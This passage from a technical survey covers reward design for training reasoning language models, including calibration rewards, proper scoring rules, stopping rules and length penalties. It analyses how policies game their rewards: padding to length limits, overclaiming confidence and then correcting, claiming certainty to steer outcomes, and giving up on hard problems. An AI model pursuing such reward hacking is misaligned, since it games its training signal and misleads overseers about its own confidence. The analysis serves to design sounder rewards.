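The extra terms also make the reward improper. If both weights equal $\lambda$ and the answer is right with probability $p$, the best stated confidence in the answer is

$$c_a=\frac{p}{1+\lambda p(1-p)},$$

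and the best confidence in the reasoning is $p\,c_a$. With $\lambda=1$ and $p=0.7$, these are 0.58 and 0.40. The reward pays for understatement, which may be useful in practice because policies trained on outcomes tend to be overconfident.

Lee and Lee trained three policies on mathematics, then tested each on six mathematics benchmarks and six benchmarks in other areas, such as general knowledge and science.

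| Policy | Reward | Mathematics, accuracy | Mathematics, ECE | Other, accuracy | Other, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Outcome | 56.9% | 0.40 | 47.6% | 0.50 |
| | RLCR | 54.8% | 0.22 | 46.0% | 0.20 |
| | RL-ARC | 56.5% | 0.18 | 47.3% | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B | Outcome | 66.6% | 0.32 | 47.2% | 0.48 |
| | RLCR | 66.0% | 0.16 | 51.0% | 0.22 |
| | RL-ARC | 66.1% | 0.15 | 51.6% | 0.17 |
| R1-Llama-8B | Outcome | 59.5% | 0.35 | 40.5% | 0.53 |
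| | RLCR | 52.1% | 0.29 | 42.1% | 0.28 |
| | RL-ARC | 56.7% | 0.25 | 43.3% | 0.19 |

RL-ARC was better calibrated than RLCR in every case, and the gap was larger on the unfamiliar benchmarks. The results also suggest that RLCR can lower accuracy in practice, despite the theorem. For R1-Llama-8B on mathematics, its accuracy was 7.4 points lower than with the outcome reward. One possible reason is that the expected RLCR reward can be written as $2pq-q^2$, so a small improvement in $p$ raises the reward by $2q$ times as much as it would under the outcome reward. A policy that states a confidence of $q=0.1$ gains only a fifth as much, so it has little incentive to get better at hard problems.

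*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani et al., 2026) rewards a policy for giving several answers, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average Brier penalty. On a medical dataset where several diagnoses can fit the symptoms, sets of three contained 0.77 correct diagnoses on average, compared with 0.65 for three separate answers from a policy trained with ordinary RLCR. But the first diagnosis was right only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the RLCR policy. Rewarding a set of answers encourages a policy to hedge, which suits a list of possible diagnoses better than a problem with a single answer. On short programming tasks, however, the first answer was right more often than under RLCR, 48% of the time compared with 27%.

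### Forecasters who influence the outcome

These cases share a general structure. Every proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no event has the form

$$S(q,y)=G(q)+G'(q)\,(y-q),$$

where $G$ is a convex function, meaning that its slope $G'$ never decreases. An honest forecaster who believes the probability is $p$ expects $G(p)$. If she can also choose between actions with different values of $p$, she will choose the one with the highest $G(p)$. Her choice is reliably the best one only if $G$ rises with $p$ all the way from 0 to 1. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer study payments for this situation, in which an expert both recommends an action and forecasts its result, under the name of decision scoring rules.

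The table gives $G(p)$ for four of the rewards discussed here.

| Reward | p = 0 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.4 | p = 0.7 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier rule alone | 0 | −0.09 | −0.24 | −0.21 | 0 |
| Hanson's logarithmic payment, starting from 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.92 |
| Outcome reward plus Brier term (RLCR) | 0 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.49 | 1 |
| Outcome reward plus logarithmic term | 0 | −0.23 | −0.27 | 0.09 | 1 |

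Only RLCR's reward rises throughout. It still favours predictable success as a side effect, as would any other strictly proper reward. A strict incentive for honesty requires $G$ to curve upwards, and a curved $G$ gives a higher average reward for a mixture of high and low probabilities than for their mean. Making $G$ a straight line removes this preference, but it also removes the reward for stating the right confidence.

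The situation is different when the forecaster only advises and somebody else chooses, as with a PRM that scores candidate steps for a search. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) describes Chen and Kash's model of this. An expert forecasts the result of every available action, the decision maker picks one by a rule announced in advance, and the payment depends on that action's result. An ordinary proper rule fails because nobody observes what would have happened under the other actions. The adviser in the earlier example from Othman and Sandholm exploited this by rating the better action at 0.2 instead of 0.5.

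One remedy is to choose at random, giving every action some chance, and to divide the score by the probability of the action taken. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) uses this correction. If the decision maker takes action $a$ with probability $\Phi_a$, and the forecast for it is $f_a$, the expected payment is

$$\sum_a \Phi_a\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[S(f_a,y_a)]}{\Phi_a}=\sum_a \mathbb{E}[S(f_a,y_a)].$$

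The probabilities cancel, so the adviser can't gain by steering the choice. Under the Brier rule, understating the better action now lowers her expected score by 0.09. But the decision maker must sometimes take an action that looks worse, and the score for an action taken with probability 0.05 is multiplied by 20. Such large, rare scores would make training very noisy. The remedy also doesn't help with a policy that writes its own steps, because that policy both chooses the action and forecasts its outcome.

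Competition between forecasters can achieve the same result without random choices. In *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), each forecaster receives her own score minus those of her rivals. The decision maker judges each action by its most favourable forecast and takes the one that looks best. If one forecaster falsely rates the better action at 0.2, a rival can truthfully rate it at 0.5. The decision maker then takes that action, and the truthful forecast outscores the false one by 0.09 on average. Forecasters gain nothing by steering the decision maker towards a predictable action, because it raises everyone's score equally. The paper proves that with two or more forecasters, the decision maker takes the best action in every equilibrium. The proof covers forecasters who know the same facts, whereas two PRMs may make the same errors and so fail to expose them.

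Some forecasts directly change the event they predict, which is known as performative prediction. For example, a system might spend more computation on solutions in which the policy states more confidence, so that a stated confidence of $q$ produces a success rate of $0.2+0.6q$. Only $q=0.5$ is then accurate, and its expected Brier score is −0.25. Stating 0 or 1 is wrong by 0.2 but scores −0.20, because it moves the success rate to 0.2 or 0.8 and makes the result easier to predict. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) notes that experts also often have a stake in the decision that their forecasts inform. The outcome reward gives a policy such a stake. Adding it to the Brier score in this example makes $q=1$ the best report, with an expected reward of 0.6 compared with 0.25 for the accurate report, so the policy claims to be certain but succeeds 80% of the time.

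## Setting the incentive to stop

A policy that writes its own reasoning also controls when that reasoning ends. When it learns to stop depends on how much reward another step is likely to add and how large the penalty for that step is.

### When another step is worth its cost

Let $W(h)$ be the expected reward for answering immediately from prefix $h$, and let each further step cost $c$. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) uses a criterion from Russell and Wefald's 1991 work on the value of computation. If $h'$ is the prefix after one more step, the policy should continue when

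$$\mathbb{E}[W(h')\mid h]-W(h)>c.$$

This looks only one step ahead, so it can end the reasoning too soon. Suppose the policy's current answer has a 0.4 chance of being right. One step sets up a check and leaves the chance at 0.4, and the next completes the check and raises it to 0.8. With $c=0.1$, the setup step isn't worth its cost, but the two steps together gain 0.4 for 0.2. The full rule, which *Learning When to Think* (2026) derives for reasoning with a maximum depth, compares stopping with the best possible continuation:

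$$V(h)=\max\big\{W(h),\ \mathbb{E}[V(h')\mid h]-c\big\}.$$

A PRM that forecasts success doesn't supply $W(h)$. After step A of the counting problem, the policy succeeds with probability 0.7 if it continues, but it has no answer yet, so stopping there earns nothing. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) also distinguishes a forecast of the final outcome from the quality of the answer available now, and notes that deciding whether to stop requires both.

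A stopping rule also needs to account for how much further reasoning would help, as well as the quality of the current answer. Two partial solutions may each have an answer with a 0.6 chance of being right, when one more step would raise that chance to 0.9 in one and leave it unchanged in the other. A rule that stops at a fixed confidence treats them alike. *OS-Pruner* (2026) shows that even the best fixed threshold can lose an arbitrarily large amount of value compared with the optimal stopping rule. *Re-FORC* (2025) predicts how much further reasoning would help, and stops when the improvement no longer justifies the computation. Averaged over four sets of mathematics problems, a 4-billion-parameter model used 26% less computation with this method than with a baseline, with no loss of accuracy.

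The same condition explains the padding and truncation seen in training. When step scores are summed, each filler step that scores 0.95 adds 0.85 after a penalty of 0.1, so the policy gets the most reward by continuing to the length limit. A penalty above 0.95 stops the filler, but then a useful step that scores 0.9 also loses reward, and the policy gets the most reward by writing nothing. When the reward is the lowest step score, any positive penalty makes the policy stop at the first opportunity, unless an outcome reward makes up for the penalty.

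When the outcome reward is used alone or with potential-based shaping, the gain from a step is how much it raises the chance of a correct answer. Useless steps have zero gain, so a small penalty is enough to discourage them.

### Paying for confidence

Scoring a stated probability can also reward reasoning that leaves the answer unchanged. Suppose a policy is 0.7 confident in its answer, and more reasoning would move that confidence to 0.9 or 0.5 with equal probability, without changing the answer. The table shows an honest policy's expected reward at each level of confidence.

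| Reward | 0.7 sure | 0.9 sure | 0.5 sure | Average after reasoning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 0.700 | 0.900 | 0.500 | 0.700 | 0 |
| Outcome reward plus Brier term (RLCR) | 0.490 | 0.810 | 0.250 | 0.530 | 0.040 |
| Logarithmic score | −0.611 | −0.325 | −0.693 | −0.509 | 0.102 |

With a penalty of 0.02 for continuing, the policy would stop under the outcome reward and continue under the other two. With a penalty of 0.05, it would continue only under the logarithmic score.

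The difference comes from the curvature of $G(p)$, an honest forecaster's expected payment. For small changes in belief, the gain is approximately

$$\tfrac12\,G''(p)\times\text{variance of the new belief}.$$

The outcome reward is linear, so its curvature is zero. With the Brier term, $G''=2$ everywhere and the gain equals the variance, which is 0.04 here. Under the logarithmic rule, $G''=1/(p(1-p))$, which is 4.8 at 0.7 and 21 at 0.95. If a policy is 0.95 sure and could become 0.91 or 0.99 sure, the expected gain from finding out is 0.0016 with the Brier term and about 0.019 under the logarithmic rule.

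*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives an exact version. If new information moves a forecaster's belief from $x$ to $y$, its value to her is

$$G(y)-G(x)-G'(x)(y-x),$$

a quantity called the Bregman divergence. Under the Brier rule it is the squared change in belief, 0.04 in both cases of the example. Under the logarithmic rule it is 0.116 for the move to 0.9 and 0.087 for the move to 0.5.

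In this example, the extra reward makes the policy's stated confidence more informative but doesn't produce more correct answers. That is useful if somebody uses the confidence, for instance to decide which answers to check by hand. Otherwise the designer is rewarding longer reasoning that has no benefit. The outcome reward does encourage the policy to seek information that could change its answer. If more reasoning were equally likely to leave the policy certain of its current answer or 0.6 confident in a different one, its accuracy would rise from 0.7 to 0.8.

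### How much effort a rule buys

Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg (2020) worked out how much effort different scoring rules elicit in *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision*. In their model, an expert forecasts tomorrow's toss of a biased coin. At first she considers every bias equally likely. Today she can toss the coin as often as she likes, at a cost of $c$ per toss. After $k$ heads in $n$ tosses, her estimate of the probability of heads is $(k+1)/(n+2)$. She stops when further tosses would not raise her expected payment by more than they cost.

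Each toss changes her estimate less than the one before. If the coin's true chance of heads is $p$, the next toss after $n$ is worth about $p(1-p)G''(p)/(2n^2)$. This falls below $c$ after approximately

$$n=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)\,G''(p)}{2c}}$$

tosses. Doubling every payment would double $G''$, so a fair comparison needs a common scale. Neyman and colleagues adjust each rule so that an expert who never tosses the coin expects zero, and one who knows its bias expects 1 on average over all biases. At a cost of 0.0001 per toss, the formula then gives 173 tosses of a fair coin under the Brier rule and 161 under the logarithmic rule. For a coin that lands heads 95% of the time, it gives 75 under the Brier rule and still 161 under the logarithmic one.

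Their main result describes the average error of the final estimate when tosses are cheap. As $c$ approaches zero, the error approaches

$$0.95\;c^{1/4}\int_0^1\left(\frac{x(1-x)}{G''(x)}\right)^{1/4}dx.$$

The integral is their incentivisation index, and a lower value means a more precise expert. It is 0.260 for the logarithmic rule, 0.279 for the Brier rule and 0.253 for the best possible rule, which they derive. The expert's error is about 7% lower under the logarithmic rule than under the Brier rule, and the best rule lowers it by only another 3%. The cost matters more, but its effect is also gradual, and it must fall to a sixteenth of its value to halve the error.

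The theorem assumes that every toss costs the same, and it is exact only as that cost approaches zero, though simulations gave similar results at larger costs. It also requires the curvature to stay above zero and not to change too abruptly. In this model, an expert who looks one toss ahead does almost as well as one who plans the whole sequence. A reasoning policy may need several steps before any of them helps, and its steps can change the answer it is forecasting, so the figures don't apply to it directly. Higher curvature should still strengthen the incentive to gather more information.

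Standard scoring rules can do much worse than a rule designed with more knowledge of the situation. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (2020) finds that the quadratic rule, which is the Brier rule on another scale, can be very far from optimal. For example, a policy that is 0.7 sure of its answer could be offered a bet that adds 0.3 to its reward if the answer is right and subtracts 0.7 if it is wrong. The bet's expected value is now zero. If more reasoning makes the policy 0.9 sure, which happens half the time, the bet is worth 0.2. Otherwise the policy can decline it, so the reasoning gains 0.1 on average. The Brier rule, whose rewards span the same range of 1, gives only 0.04. However, the bet doesn't reward the policy for distinguishing 0.8 from 0.9, and it works this well only if the designer knows that the policy starts at 0.7.

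### When forecasters hold back

Reporting more than once can affect a forecaster's honesty as well as her effort. Hanson's markets pay traders for each change they make to a shared forecast. A trader's last report should be honest, but an earlier one affects what other traders do before her next turn.

Suppose Alice reports, then Bob, then Alice again. If both end up revealing what they know, their combined payment depends only on the starting forecast and the last one, so whatever Bob earns comes out of Alice's share. She therefore gains by waiting until he has spoken if his information would be worth more once hers is public, and by speaking first if it would be worth less.

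*Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) turns this idea into a general theorem. Signals are substitutes if each is worth less when the forecast already reflects more of the others. The strong version requires this even when the forecast reflects only a blurred form of another signal. If the scoring rule is strictly proper, different signals always lead to different beliefs, and the signals are strict, strong substitutes, then traders reveal their information early. Specifically, for every set of traders and every order of trading, in every Bayes–Nash equilibrium (where no trader can gain by changing strategy alone), each trader reports truthfully before the next newcomer's first turn, and the last newcomer does so before the market closes. If the signals are instead strict, strong complements, each worth more alongside the others, traders delay as long as possible in every perfect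 Bayesian equilibrium, a stricter kind of equilibrium.

Whether signals are substitutes depends partly on the scoring rule. Schoenebeck and colleagues consider an event with a prior probability of 2% and forecasters whose independent observations are each right 80% of the time. Successive observations in favour of the event raise its probability to about 8%, then 25%, then 57%. Under the quadratic rule, the third report has the highest expected payment, so a forecaster who expects to be first will wait. Under the logarithmic rule, the first report has the highest expected payment, because an observation of this kind can only become less informative as others arrive. *The Structure of Signals* (2012) describes an earlier result that fits this pattern, in which honest reporting is an equilibrium when signals are independent given the outcome, but forecasters can profit by bluffing when signals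 are independent overall and only become informative in combination.

Bluffing means misleading the others and then profiting from the correction. *Truthfulness in Repeated Predictions* (Ban, 2017) analyses two experts who forecast a yes-or-no event under the logarithmic rule, where one expert forecasts both before and after the other. The expert who forecasts twice should be honest the first time only if one of the two already knows everything the other knows. However, if all signals follow a joint normal distribution with known variances, the logarithmic rule makes every report honest, whatever the schedule.

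New information can also create a reason to wait. *The Strategy of Experts for Repeated Predictions* (Ban, Azar and Mansour, 2017) gives an example in which the public receives one noisy signal, and an expert receives one signal before the public does and another after. Every signal misses the outcome by the same amount, and each of the expert's signals is equally likely to miss in the same direction as the public's or in the opposite direction. Anyone who sees two signals with opposite errors can average them to learn the outcome exactly. If the expert reveals his first signal, there is a 50% chance that the public will learn the outcome before he can announce it. If he hides it, he has a 75% chance of announcing the outcome himself.

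In their main model, by contrast, the market and the expert follow normal random walks towards the outcome, and the expert does best to report honestly whenever he learns something. This result depends on his being able to revise his report. *When should an expert make a prediction?* (Azar, Ban and Mansour, 2016) shows that an expert who can report only once should wait until his forecast differs enough from the market's, and better-informed experts should wait for a larger difference.

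### One policy or several

A single policy that writes every step receives the reward for each one. Without discounting, the intermediate forecasts cancel out of the total reward, so timing doesn't matter. Moving the forecast from 0.4 to 0.7 and then to 0.9 earns the same total as staying at 0.4 before moving to 0.9. Dropping to 0.1 first also earns the same total, because nobody else trades on the misleading forecast. The policy may still have bad incentives about which outcome to bring about, but it gains no reward by hiding or delaying what it has found.

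With discounting, the total reward again depends on when the score changes. Suppose the reward is the change in the PRM's score, and rewards count for 10% less with each step. A policy that goes straight from 0.4 to 0.7 earns 0.30. If it instead makes an overconfident claim that scores 0.9 and then corrects itself to 0.7, it earns $0.5-0.9\times0.2=0.32$, because the later drop is discounted. Potential-based shaping removes this incentive to overclaim first and correct later, as long as it uses the same discount factor as the outcome reward.

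Length limits can have a similar effect. If a policy reaches the limit after an overrated claim but before the score falls, it keeps the gain. The training code can prevent this by setting the final score to zero for unfinished solutions as well as finished ones.

Timing also matters if separate models are rewarded for separate steps. A planner that gets another turn after a checker may get a higher reward by leaving out a detail the checker could use. Several models searching for the same fact may race to report it first. In one example from Schoenebeck and colleagues, forecasters with identical signals put so much effort into being first that it cancels out the entire value of the information.

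### Charging for length

The simplest way to make a policy stop is to subtract a fixed penalty from its reward for each token or step. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports training Llama-3.2-1B with GRPO on a reward of 1 for a correct answer minus 0.005 per token. After 50 updates, the average solution to a grade-school problem had shrunk from 78.4 to 29.4 tokens, and accuracy had fallen from 53.9% to 35.6%.

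The average reward rose from $0.539-0.392=0.147$ to $0.356-0.147=0.209$ because the token penalty fell by 0.245, while accuracy fell by only 0.183. With a penalty below about 0.0037 per token, the longer solutions would have earned more reward. On a harder version of the same problems, where accuracy fell from 15.3% to 8.1%, the penalty would have to be below about 0.0012. At 0.005, both the long and the short solutions to those problems had a negative average reward, so a policy trained for that reward would do best to give up immediately.

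No single length penalty suits every problem. The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model that generates search queries, notes that a short response may reflect an easy request or a low-effort guess, and a long one may contain repetition or a necessary inference. Rewarding an exact target length is no better, because the model can reach the target with filler. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that length mainly affects accuracy on questions that a model answers correctly between 25% and 75% of the time. On those questions, accuracy was highest near the average length of the correct responses and lower for much shorter or longer ones. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* therefore penalizes correct responses only when they exceed a reference length, and divides the penalty among the steps according to how much progress each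 one made.

A soft length penalty does not affect most responses. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) applies no penalty until a response enters a buffer before the length limit, then increases the penalty linearly up to the limit. With a limit of 10,000 tokens and a buffer of 2,000, a response of 9,000 tokens would receive half the full penalty. This gives the policy no reason to remove padding from responses that end before the buffer. Near the limit, the policy may learn to guess, because responses cut off at the limit always receive the full penalty.

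The method also reduces the penalty for correct responses to hard problems, but long attempts at hard problems usually fail. Suppose a policy solves a problem 10% of the time, the penalty for a correct response is scaled by that success rate, and the penalty for a wrong response is halved. A correct response then receives only 10% of the ordinary penalty, but the penalty across all attempts averages $0.1\times0.1+0.9\times0.5=46\%$ of the ordinary one. The policy still has an incentive to cut its reasoning short on hard problems unless the penalty for wrong responses is also small.

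### Predicting the remaining length

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Value Model*, trained a model called LenVM to predict how much longer a response will continue. They assign a reward of $-(1-\gamma)$ to each token, where $\gamma$ is a discount factor slightly below 1. With $n$ tokens left, the discounted total is

$$-(1-\gamma^n).$$

One set of models used $\gamma=0.997$, which gives −0.26 with 100 tokens left and −0.95 with 1,000 left. LenVM learns to predict this number from the text so far, with the lengths of sampled responses as its only training signal.

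A designer could add LenVM's prediction to the training objective, which would put a real penalty on length, or use it as the potential in potential-based shaping. With shaping, a token gets a higher reward if it appears to bring the end closer. As with any potential, shaping leaves the best policy unchanged only if the terms cancel, which here requires the discount factor to match the one for the outcome reward.

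Using the same discount for the outcome reward and the shaping term is harder than it looks. If both use $\gamma=0.997$, a correct answer is worth 0.74 after 100 tokens and 0.05 after 1,000. This heavily penalizes length, and the policy may answer before it has finished working. If the outcome reward is undiscounted and the shaping term keeps $\gamma=0.997$, the terms no longer cancel, and each token adds a bonus of $1-\gamma$ times the size of the potential. With accurate predictions, these bonuses add up to about 0.04 over 100 tokens and 2.05 over 1,000, so at full strength the shaping would give more reward for length than for a correct answer.

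Even with the right discount, shaping can encourage premature conclusions if the algorithm gives most weight to immediate rewards. Zhang, Yang and colleagues found that predicted response length rose at words such as "wait", "think" and "try", and fell at words such as "therefore", "clearly" and "perfect". Such an algorithm would favour "therefore" over "wait", even where the policy should check its work.

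LenVM was used to choose shorter continuations while a fixed model was writing, not to train a policy. This worked better than cruder ways of stopping. On MATH500, raising the probability of the token that ends a response gave 28.6% accuracy at an average of 307 tokens, compared with 45.6% at 306 tokens with LenVM. But shortening responses still reduced accuracy. On the 2025 AIME, a 30-billion-parameter model fell from 60.0% accuracy at 6,595 tokens to 54.2% at 5,611. LenVM predicts when a response will end, not whether its answer is right, so a policy about to guess a wrong answer looks just as close to finishing as one about to write the right answer.
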